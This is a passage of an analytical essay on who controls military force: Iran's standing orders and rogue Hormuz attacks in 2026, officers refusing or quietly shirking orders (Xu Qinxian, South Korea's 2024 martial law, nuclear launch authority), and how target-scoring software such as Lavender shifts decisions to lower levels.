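According to the Institute for the Study of War, which has the most detailed account of the attacks, fast boats probably intimidated or fired on at least four ships, all of which turned back. The ships seem to have been on the route through Iranian waters that Iran had told them to use, and one was probably Iranian. A confused local commander might explain this, but on the same day Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy, announced that Iran would supervise and control traffic until the war ended. The military's main wartime headquarters also defended the closure, citing the American blockade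 of Iranian ports.

Local commanders acting alone would not have had such support within hours. The institute concludes that the Guards' new commander, General Ahmad Vahidi, and his allies probably closed the strait deliberately, to pressure Washington and show who controlled the negotiations. Its account of Vahidi's role relies partly on Iran International, an opposition broadcaster. The broadcaster's report, *IRGC takes de facto control of Iran government amid deepening power struggle* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that the Guards were already blocking the president's appointments. The public statements of 18 April are stronger evidence, and they are enough to rule out a unit acting on its own.

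On 18 April, Iranian units were obeying a part of their government other than the foreign minister, Araghchi. Anyone who had heard only him would have thought they were defying the government. Ship captains and foreign diplomats had taken his word as an order to the navy, which he had no authority to give.

### The attack that ended the June agreement

A stronger case for unauthorised force came in July. The Times of Israel's *Iran hardliners launched Hormuz attacks in defiance of leaders, undermining US deal* reports that Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the fighting. On the night of 6–7 July, Iranian forces attacked three commercial ships in the strait and set a Qatari gas tanker on fire. Pezeshkian was in Iraq for part of Khamenei's funeral.

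*How Iranian hard-liners prevailed and sabotaged peace deal with US* gives the fullest account, based on Fassihi's interviews with officials and members of the Guards for the New York Times. President Pezeshkian telephoned Vahidi and demanded an explanation for the attack. Vahidi replied that he had not authorised it and that neither he nor the National Security Council had known about it. Others told the president that commanders in the field had acted under a standing order, which allowed them to attack any ship that violated Iran's control of the strait without approval from central command.

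The government and the security forces investigated and traced the decision to Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief of the Guards who had opposed the agreement from the start. Generals told Pezeshkian privately that the new supreme leader had approved the attack, and he asked for proof. By the next morning the United States had bombed Iran in response, and the two countries were at war again.

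Almost all of Fassihi's sources are anonymous, and many may belong to the side that lost the argument, which gains from blaming a small faction. Vahidi also had reason to deny involvement, since the Institute for the Study of War describes him as an opponent of compromise who oversaw earlier missile and drone attacks. The Guards' headquarters routinely claimed responsibility for attacks but never claimed this one, which supports his denial. Iranian officials told Washington within hours that rogue operators were to blame. That could also have been an excuse, but it did not prevent the American strikes.

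If Fassihi's sources are right, both delegation and loss of control contributed to the attack. The commanders had permission to fire, but the president and the head of the Guards did not know they were going to. Taeb would have needed only to persuade a few commanders that the ships met a condition in an order they already had. In its official explanation for the collapse of the agreement, Iran complained that Washington had slipped ships through a part of the strait outside Iranian control. A commander who believed that could have thought he was enforcing the rules.

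The staged explosion at Mukden worked similarly. When units have standing permission to fight under certain conditions, someone who wants a war can create those conditions or claim they exist. The government may learn the truth within days, but by then the other side has responded.

Nobody in Tehran seems to have narrowed the standing order when Iran signed the June memorandum, so commanders could still lawfully attack ships that the diplomats had agreed to let through. On 11 July, Araghchi was in Oman again, trying to calm the situation. Within a day there were reports of Iranian strikes on Omani territory (Hilotin, 2026, *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran*).

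### Why the permission is hard to take back

Mosaic defence makes retaliation very likely because only some of the units have to survive. Suppose that each of the 31 commands has just a 20 per cent chance of surviving the first strikes and firing back. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8³¹ ≈ 99.9 per cent

A ceasefire requires every unit to stop. Suppose that all 31 commands are still working and that each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an order to stop and obeying it. The chance that all of them stop is

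0.95³¹ ≈ 20 per cent

These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the commands as independent. In practice a single broadcast might reach all of them, as something apparently did when the attacks on Qatar stopped. But an enemy that destroys the capital's communications also makes it harder for the surviving leaders to call off their forces.

Even if an order to cease fire arrives, a commander has to believe it is genuine. He has instructions to keep fighting if he loses contact with Tehran, and he knows the enemy would like him to stop. One analyst told RFE/RL he suspected the United States and Israel of running psychological operations against the Guards. A careful commander might therefore ignore a genuine order if it came from someone he did not know.

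He also needs to know who has the right to give that order. Eisenhower's commanders had to defer to any lawful successor they could reach, but in Iran the instructions in force on 1 March apparently came from a leader who had died. Later that month, senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba Khamenei to succeed him, reportedly under pressure from Vahidi, Taeb and other men from the Guards. By mid-November Mojtaba had not appeared in public, and nobody outside a small circle had heard his voice.

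Fassihi's sources describe how Pezeshkian tried to speak to Khamenei in May. The president rode around in an ambulance with blacked-out windows while officials set up a video link. A man on the screen said he was passing messages to and from the supreme leader. Pezeshkian later told an ally that he was not sure he had communicated with Khamenei. If the president can't tell, a missile commander in a distant province has even less chance of checking an order given in Khamenei's name.

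### Control from the centre after July

In August, statements issued in Khamenei's name made several changes to the military leadership. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he told General Ali Abdollahi, the new chief of the general staff, to merge the staff with the main wartime headquarters and streamline military decisions. That could make units easier to recall, since fewer offices could give them conflicting orders. But Khamenei also put Taeb in charge of the Basij. If Taeb was behind the July attack, he gained a command within weeks of it, much as the Mukden plotters rose after 1931.

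New general instructions may also have given units more freedom to attack. *Iran pursues expanded deterrence strategy, calls for new regional security order*, an article in the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the state, reports that Khamenei told commanders to respond to threats immediately and without geographical limits. A spokesman for the Guards said the force had begun planning for targets in more places. These statements don't show that local commanders may now choose those targets themselves, but a unit cut off from Tehran could read such an instruction very broadly.

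By mid-November six members of the National Security Council were making the main decisions together, according to Infobae's *Irán funciona sin un líder supremo* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist. The six included Vahidi, Abdollahi, President Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Araghchi. The president and foreign minister therefore had a say in decisions about war, which they had lacked in March. On 9 November Qatari diplomats delivered a new, more flexible Iranian proposal to the White House.

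The same article quotes Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, who says that Iran no longer has a clear final arbiter. The six must agree on the most important questions, but each has some freedom to act in his own area. If all six must consent to withdraw a standing order, any one of them can keep it in force by objecting. Taeb is not one of the six and is not clearly under their command. His men have been handing out rifles to supporters of the regime and teaching them to shoot.

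## When do officers refuse orders?

In July 2026 Iran's president could not stop commanders who were willing to fire. Leaders have the opposite problem when they order an attack and their officers don't want to carry it out. Soldiers who refuse can prevent a president from killing his own citizens, but they can also leave an elected government unable to defend itself.

An officer can refuse openly, or he can avoid carrying out an order without ever saying no.

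| Conduct | What the officer does | What his superiors see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Says that he will not carry out the order | Disobedience | A Chinese general told to enforce martial law in 1989 |
| Delay | Asks questions, waits for confirmation or withholds a permission | Caution or slow paperwork | A South Korean colonel who held up helicopters in 2024 |
| Token compliance | Sends troops who don't do the job | Obedience, until someone checks the result | Tunisian soldiers guarding police stations in 2011 |

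Feaver would call all three shirking. During the Tunisian uprising, the army posted soldiers at police stations and ruling-party offices, but they typically looked away when protesters attacked, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*. Such token compliance is safer for an officer than open refusal because his superiors are less likely to detect it. But other officers are more likely to hear about an open refusal, which can affect what they do.

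### What the other officers will do

An officer who refuses orders alone will probably go to prison, but if most of the army refuses too, the government may fall. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of military coups on this problem in *Seizing power*, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Officers in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Orbach (2017), reviewing the book in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that these officers felt responsible for their soldiers and wanted to be on the winning side.

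Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, in which each officer does best by making the same choice as the others. Plotters therefore try to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded, since it will succeed if enough of them believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

The same reasoning applies to an order to fire on a crowd. Suppose that refusing alone costs an officer 10, because he goes to prison, and that refusing along with most other officers costs him nothing. If he obeys while most others refuse, the government falls and its successors punish him, which costs him 5. Firing on civilians also costs him *c*, which depends on how strongly he objects to it. If *p* is the chance that most other officers will refuse, he does better by refusing when

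10 × (1 − p) < c + 5p, or p > (10 − c) / 15

An officer with no objection to the order (c = 0) refuses only if he thinks the chance that most others will refuse (*p*) is more than 67 per cent. If he objects strongly (c = 6), 27 per cent is enough. If c is above 10, he refuses even if he is certain to be alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few determined officers can matter so much. When others hear that these officers have refused, *p* rises for everyone, and officers with weaker objections may follow.

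The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin reconstructed the fall of Tunisia's President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011 hour by hour, partly from a leaked judicial investigation. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) summarises his research. The head of an elite unit protecting the Interior Ministry contacted the commanders of similar units and gave them partly misleading information. They changed sides one after another, and Ben Ali lost his protection and fled. Gallopin thinks this mattered far more than old grievances in the ranks.

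Even a false report that an officer refused orders can influence protesters and the regime. Newspapers called General Rachid Ammar, the head of Tunisia's army, "the man who said no" because he had supposedly rejected an order to fire on protesters. He testified in April 2011 that nobody had given him such an order. Grewal argues in *A rumor about the army's refusal to repress protesters emboldened the resistance* that the false story encouraged protesters and confused the regime.

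Singh's critics accept that expectations matter but think he explains too much with them. Orbach points to Japan in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down, and support collapsed because officers considered his word final. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz objects to Singh's use of a failed coup in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the flow of information, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. In the formula, those officers would have had much to lose by joining the plot, whatever others did. The theory is also hard to test, since researchers usually rely on interviews held long afterwards to learn what officers expected.

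### Ties to the crowd and rival forces

Soldiers find it harder to attack people like themselves. In a survey published by Good Authority, a political science site, Sharan Grewal asked 72 retired senior Tunisian officers how they would respond to an order to fire on protesters. Officers from the country's poor interior, where many of the protests began, were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as officers from the coast. Rulers know this and often recruit soldiers from their own group. In 2011 Syria's president relied on a military dominated by his Alawite minority to fight a largely Sunni uprising, and Bahrain's monarchy used Sunni troops against mostly Shia protesters.

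Algeria's rulers had bought the army's loyalty with money and political influence, which mostly benefited senior officers, rather than by filling it with one ethnic group. During the mass protests of 2019 and 2020, Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, surveyed 2,235 people who said they were serving or former military personnel. He asked whether "the military" would carry out an order to repress the protesters. Of those who answered, 73.5 per cent expected it to refuse and 10.5 per cent expected it to agree.

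Grewal asked about the military as a whole partly because soldiers base their own decisions on what they expect others to do. He recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, so they probably don't represent the Algerian forces, and about two-thirds of them had already left the service. He did remove anyone who got the order of two ranks wrong or gave inconsistent answers. The army never fired on the protesters. This fits the survey but doesn't confirm it, because there is no sign that the army was ordered to fire.

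Grewal attributes the restraint mainly to the protesters' conduct and to many soldiers' regret over the 1992 coup, which had led to a decade of civil war. The protesters were peaceful and chanted that the army and the people were brothers, which was literally true of some conscripts. But respondents became more willing to support repression when reminded in the survey that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces, so demanding civilian control can make soldiers more likely to attack the people who demand it.

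Governments also guard against disobedience by building rival forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police, outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d’état* that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist the coup. However, it doesn't make attempts less frequent, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin adds that rival forces make a coup more likely to grow into a civil war.

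A ruler with a second force that rivals the army can use it if the army refuses to fire, but armies with such rivals are more likely to refuse. Tunisia's army had worse pay and equipment than the Interior Ministry's forces and little influence over policy. In Grewal's survey of retired Tunisian army officers, those dissatisfied with the army's influence over policy were significantly more willing to side with protesters.

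### What the law asks of a soldier

Soldiers in many countries must refuse a plainly unlawful order. After Israeli border police killed dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956, a military court held that such an order has a "black flag" flying over it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lets a soldier use superior orders as a defense only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

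American military law presumes that a superior's order is lawful, except for "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". Lawyers for Senator Mark Kelly quoted that rule in a case described by Rizzo in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. A soldier who refuses an order risks a court later finding it lawful, but he can also be guilty if he carries out a plainly criminal one. If he obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful, the law usually protects him as long as an ordinary soldier could not have known it was unlawful.

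The rule works best for simple orders, such as one to shoot prisoners. It is much harder to apply when an order's legality depends on intelligence a soldier hasn't seen or on a constitutional question that judges dispute. A clear, well-known rule may also help officers predict what others will do. If every captain knows that shooting prisoners is a crime, each can expect the others to object and is less likely to be alone in refusing.

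### The general who would not lead his army into Beijing

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded China's 38th Group Army, an elite force based near Beijing, during the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A military court tried him in secret, on 17 March 1990 according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). A six-hour video of the trial spread on social media outside China on 25 November 2025, according to Nspirement.

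Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives the proceedings in English. Xu was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones when his headquarters telephoned him at noon on 18 May 1989. At about four o'clock, Liu Zhenhua, the political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, and other leaders gave him an oral order from the Central Military Commission to bring roughly 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, to enforce martial law in the capital by 20 May. Xu asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns.

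Xu told the court that he had called the protests a mass political movement that needed a political solution. He thought the police should be enough if force was necessary, and that if the army had to come, it should wait in the suburbs. He said the battle lines were clear in war, but in Beijing good and bad people were mixed together, as were soldiers and civilians. He had warned that whoever carried out the task might become "a sinner of history". He had also told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

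Xu still passed the order on by telephone to Wang Fuyi, the political commissar of the 38th Group Army. Wang testified that Xu gave him the order, then said he disagreed with it and could not command the operation. Xu told the judge that the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and argued that it was less serious than obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel.

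It isn't clear how far Xu objected to the legality of the order. Witnesses said he wanted China's legislature, the National People's Congress, to discuss it and had said such an order should not come in the Communist Party's name. Xu admitted suggesting that the Congress could discuss it but denied the rest. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, finds his denial plausible because an officer of Xu's rank was unlikely to dispute the Party's command of the army.

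It is also unclear how much it mattered to Xu that the order was oral. In later years he privately suggested that this was a problem, although he admitted that written orders often followed oral ones. At the trial he said he had preferred a written order only because he had a poor memory and mistakes would be hard to investigate later. He had good reason to play down any legal challenge in court, and the prosecutors had good reason to exaggerate it.

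Xu's refusal also lasted less than a day. According to Torigian, fellow officers persuaded him on 19 May to lead the troops, and he began giving instructions. They did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him.

The 38th Group Army set out without Xu. Crowds blocked it from entering the centre on 20 May, but on the night of 3 June it fought its way in from the west and killed many civilians. Xu had correctly argued at his trial that the soldiers would enforce martial law whether or not he commanded them.

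The court sentenced General Xu Qinxian to five years in prison. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets, according to Global Military Justice Reform's *More on the court-martial of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), which quotes the New York Times. He died in 2021, aged 85.

China's leaders seem to have understood that other commanders might follow him. News of his refusal quickly reached the students, and prosecutors later read out leaflets that called him a hero of democracy. Torigian thinks Yang wanted to make an example of him. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, the first deployment failed amid confusion, shirking and insubordination. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, then brought in troops from remote regions after intense indoctrination, so that everyone would expect the crackdown to succeed. In the formula, this reduced both *c* and *p*.

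### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. Enough lawmakers got past the blockade to hold a vote, and they unanimously rejected the decree. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law*.

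Several officers helped the lawmakers by doing less than their superiors wanted.

| Officer | Position | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Operations chief, Capital Defense Command | Withheld permission for special forces helicopters to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, which delayed them by about 40 minutes |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Commander of a security group in the same command | Questioned an order to bring out lawmakers and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly |
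| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Special forces battalion commander | Received an order to drag out lawmakers and did not carry it out |
| Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Army Special Warfare Command | Sent troops into the Assembly but, by his account, did not force through Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out |

Much of this comes from the officers' own testimony, given after the decree had failed, when they had good reason to emphasise their reluctance. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. But the helicopters did arrive late, and the troops in the building did not stop the vote, which took place about two and a half hours after the declaration.

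Two South Korean courts have treated token compliance by soldiers and police as having helped protect the constitution. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. When a Seoul court sentenced the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, in January 2026, it also praised soldiers and police who had resisted unlawful orders or taken only a passive part.

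On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon and five others. "The core of this case lies in sending the military to the National Assembly," the judges said, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). The court sentences below come from JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*.

| Defendant | Position in December 2024 | Sentence |
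|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years |
| Noh Sang-won | Former head of Defense Intelligence Command | 18 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years |
| Mok Hyun-tae | Head of the Assembly's guards | 3 years |

The court acquitted two other defendants, a military investigator and a police official, for lack of evidence, according to Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. Yoon appealed on 24 February, Kim (2026) reported in *Former President Yoon files appeal against insurrection trial verdict*. Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

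In a related case in April 2026, the Seoul High Court held that public officials must act lawfully and don't have to follow unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The court convicted Yoon of abusing his power over presidential aides, whom he had told to prepare false guidance for foreign journalists. A lower court had acquitted him on that charge because it found that the aides had to follow his instructions. The Supreme Court upheld the High Court's sentence in July.

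In October an appeal court reduced the 25-year sentence of the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that the judges inferred from his career that he fully understood the decree was unconstitutional. Han's sentence is now 15 years, down from 23.

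These rulings concern civilians and don't create a general duty for soldiers to resist. But if judges infer knowledge from experience, a general will find it harder than a private to claim he didn't know an order was illegal. Refusing part of an order doesn't excuse carrying out the rest. Prosecutors charged Kwak for sending his troops, while the government decorated the two colonels and the battalion commander in 2025.

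South Korean officers had better reasons than Xu to expect that others would hesitate. Television showed citizens and lawmakers confronting the troops. In 1996 a court had sentenced the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan to death for insurrection, though an appeals court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment. An officer who remembered that trial knew that obeying could be dangerous if the decree failed.

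### Asking about a nuclear order

A missile officer has far less information for judging an order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force officer who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It argued that he didn't need to know whether an order was lawful, and a board recommended his discharge. His appeals failed, and he left the service in 1975.

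Hering, who had not refused any order, had noticed that the authentication codes prove only who sent an order. A crew that receives a valid message doesn't know what has happened in the world or what the president's advisers have told him, so it can rarely judge whether the strike is plainly illegal. A crew's refusal also might not stop the launch, because commands from two of the five crews in a Minuteman squadron can fire its missiles.

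Senior commanders have more information and more time to object. At a Senate hearing in 2017, General Robert Kehler said that the military would refuse an illegal launch order, but he could not say exactly what would happen after a commander refused. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said at the same hearing that a president could then replace the commander or the secretary of defense. A few days later, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said at a conference that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and that the two of them would work out lawful options.

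Kehler and Hyten described a conversation in which the president accepts legal advice. Military lawyers also review the standard strike plans in advance, which makes an order to use one look lawful. Carrying out the plan could still be illegal if, for example, no threat justified it, but an officer would have only minutes to argue this. Kehler and Hyten's assurances are therefore strongest when a president wants to attack without provocation and weakest in a crisis, when a warning of attack may be wrong.

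CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes another limit on the president's authority. Because he decides alone, the people who supply his information and criteria have enormous influence over him. An adviser can therefore shape a nuclear decision without refusing an order.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to prepare for a dangerous order. In August 1974, as President Nixon was about to resign, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Nixon's state of mind. He reportedly told military leaders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Some accounts say that he meant nuclear orders in particular and that the military leaders could check with Henry Kissinger instead. No written instruction has been found, and the story is based largely on what Schlesinger and others said afterwards.

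On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask about safeguards against an unstable president. Milley then went over the launch procedures with senior officers at the Pentagon's command centre. According to *Peril*, a 2021 book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told them not to act on an order unless he was involved, and he had each of them confirm that they understood.

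Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he knew he was not in the chain of command. He said the procedures already included him as an adviser and he had only reminded the officers of them. He also defended two calls to his Chinese counterpart, one in October 2020 and one in January 2021, on the day of Pelosi's call, which he said were meant to assure China that the United States would not attack. He said he had coordinated both with defence officials, but Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January, denied authorising the call made that month. Trump called Milley's conduct treason.

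Those who consider such interventions a necessary safeguard argue that one person can order the use of nuclear weapons and nobody can reverse it afterwards. Congress and the cabinet can remove a president, but not within minutes. An officer who insists on the full procedure gives a president time to reconsider and others time to notice that something is wrong.

Critics call it a breach of civilian control. They argue that voters elected the president, not the general, and that Congress and the cabinet should deal with an unstable president. A chairman who can block a reckless strike could also block a lawful one, and a later chairman might use the same power to pursue his own policy. An enemy who believed generals might overrule the president could doubt that the United States would retaliate.

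Schlesinger was in the chain of command, so he had a better claim than Milley to see an order before it reached the forces. Neither had a legal veto over a nuclear launch. It is unclear from public accounts whether Milley only reminded officers to call him or told them not to act without him. A reminder would have protected a procedure that presidents had approved, but an instruction not to act without him would have given practical control to a man without formal authority, which is harder to defend even if his fears were justified.

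### The officer on submarine B-59

Vasily Arkhipov is often called the man who prevented a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The crew had no contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board.

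Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Orlov was not sure whether Arkhipov talked him out of it or Savitsky calmed down by himself. The popular version, in which three officers voted and only Arkhipov said no, goes well beyond what Orlov described. The captain of another submarine in the group doubted Orlov's account altogether.

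In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a different moment of danger, after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. He said that a captain could easily have thought he was under attack, dived and prepared to fire. By his account, the officers realised in time that the Americans were not shooting at them. Both accounts were given from memory decades later, so although it is reasonable to believe the danger was real, we can't be sure that Arkhipov ended it.

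Whatever Arkhipov did, he was not defying his government, because Moscow had not ordered an attack. If he restrained Savitsky, he helped his political leaders keep control over a weapon on a submarine they could not contact. The B-59 incident is therefore a poor precedent for refusing a president's order, though it shows the value of having a second senior officer present.

### The dispute over reminding American troops

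On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds published a 90-second video telling American service members they could refuse illegal orders. They did not name any such orders. At the time, American forces were attacking boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and Trump had sent National Guard troops to several cities run by Democrats. American commanders and allies had questioned whether the boat strikes were legal, according to *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026).

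Trump accused the lawmakers of "sedition at the highest level" and suggested they should be executed, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, could act directly only against Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain still under the Pentagon's jurisdiction. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him for what he called "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension.

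A grand jury refused to indict the six lawmakers in February. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Hegseth's measures, ruling that they probably violated Kelly's right to free speech. Leon found that no court had applied the speech limits for active-duty troops to retired ones. At the appeal hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges noted that the service academies teach the same principle, but the third seemed at least somewhat sympathetic to the government. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

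The case is about who may speak, so it won't decide whether the boat strikes were lawful or what a soldier should do about them. Bowden reports in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s plan to punish Mark Kelly* that Republicans dismissed the idea that Trump would ever give an unlawful order. A more serious objection is that the video did not tell soldiers how to recognise an unlawful order. A sailor who hears that some current orders may be illegal, but not which, could hesitate over a lawful one. The lawmakers could answer that they were repeating settled law and that naming particular orders would have interfered much more with the chain of command.

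Most American troops already know that they have a duty to disobey unlawful orders. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members in June 2025, five months before the video, and found that about four in five understood this duty. Nine per cent said they would obey any order, and another 9 per cent did not know.

The same researchers tested whether reminding troops of their duty to disobey unlawful orders would change their answers. When asked whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent of troops who got no reminder said yes. The share was 56 per cent among those first asked to think and write about the duty. A reminder seems to make troops more willing to refuse, as the lawmakers hoped and Hegseth feared, but more than half still said they would obey.

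## Who decides when software selects the targets?

The troops in the 2025 survey knew that the order they were considering would destroy a city full of civilians, but an officer who approves a target proposed by software may see only a name, a location and a number. He can hardly refuse an unlawful strike if nothing on his screen suggests that it is unlawful.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. It doesn't fire weapons or change who has formal authority. But someone has to decide what data it uses, how it ranks people and how many it proposes as targets, and those choices can matter more than the final approval.

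### From sensor to strike

Practice differs between armed forces, but a strike on a person picked out by software usually goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who usually sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Phone records, drone video and other intelligence go into the system | Intelligence staff, who decide which sources to use and how old they may be |
| Score | The software rates how closely each person resembles known militants | The developer, using examples that intelligence staff have labelled |
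| Threshold | Everyone above a certain score goes forward | Unit staff |
| Target list | Staff add a location, a weapon and an estimate of civilian deaths | The commander, within casualty limits that a minister may set |
| Human approval | An officer accepts or rejects each target | The commander, who decides what the officer must check |
| Weapon | A crew or a machine attacks | The minister, through the rules of engagement |

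Ministers have rules for the last three steps because those steps existed long before the software, but they may have no rules for the score or the threshold.

Suppose a system scores 10,000 people and 100 of them are above the threshold. The commander wants more targets, so a staff officer lowers the threshold and the list grows to 1,000. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name, the review takes

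100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5 hours 33 minutes

One officer can still get through the longer list in a shift. If the unit allows him only the original half hour, he has two seconds for each name. At ten minutes each, he would need about a week without sleep.

The people added to the list have lower scores, so the software is more likely to be wrong about them. Suppose that 10 of the first 100 people and 360 of the next 900 are not militants. The longer list has ten times as many people and 37 times as many mistakes. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes on each list, 5 innocent people remain on the short list and 185 on the long one.

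The rules set above the unit haven't changed. The minister still permits attacks only on militants, and an officer still approves every name. But the unit now kills people on much weaker evidence, and most ministers would expect to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. General Lavelle's reading of the bombing rules also changed policy from below, but false reports exposed it. A staff officer can lower a threshold without anyone lying, so there may be no false reports to expose the change.

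### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to his article in +972 Magazine, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

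About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list without examining why the software had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, a team of 20 could check all 37,000 names in just over ten hours.

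If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The rate may have been different, because the threshold kept changing. One officer said the number of suspects depended on where they set the threshold for a Hamas operative. When they defined the term more broadly, the system began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. A sample measures a list's accuracy at one threshold, so the commander needs a new sample each time the threshold changes.

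The officers said that the army had also set a limit on how many civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior militant, at times 15 or 20. People much lower in the chain of command made other decisions. One officer recalled that because the number of attacks had fallen, he had decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked suspects to their homes. He later thought this had been a serious decision, and said that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

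The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Some kind of scoring system almost certainly existed. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. How carefully officers reviewed the names is less certain. The six sources are anonymous, and other units may have worked differently. But several described conduct of their own that reflects badly on them, which makes their accounts more believable.

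### The school in Minab

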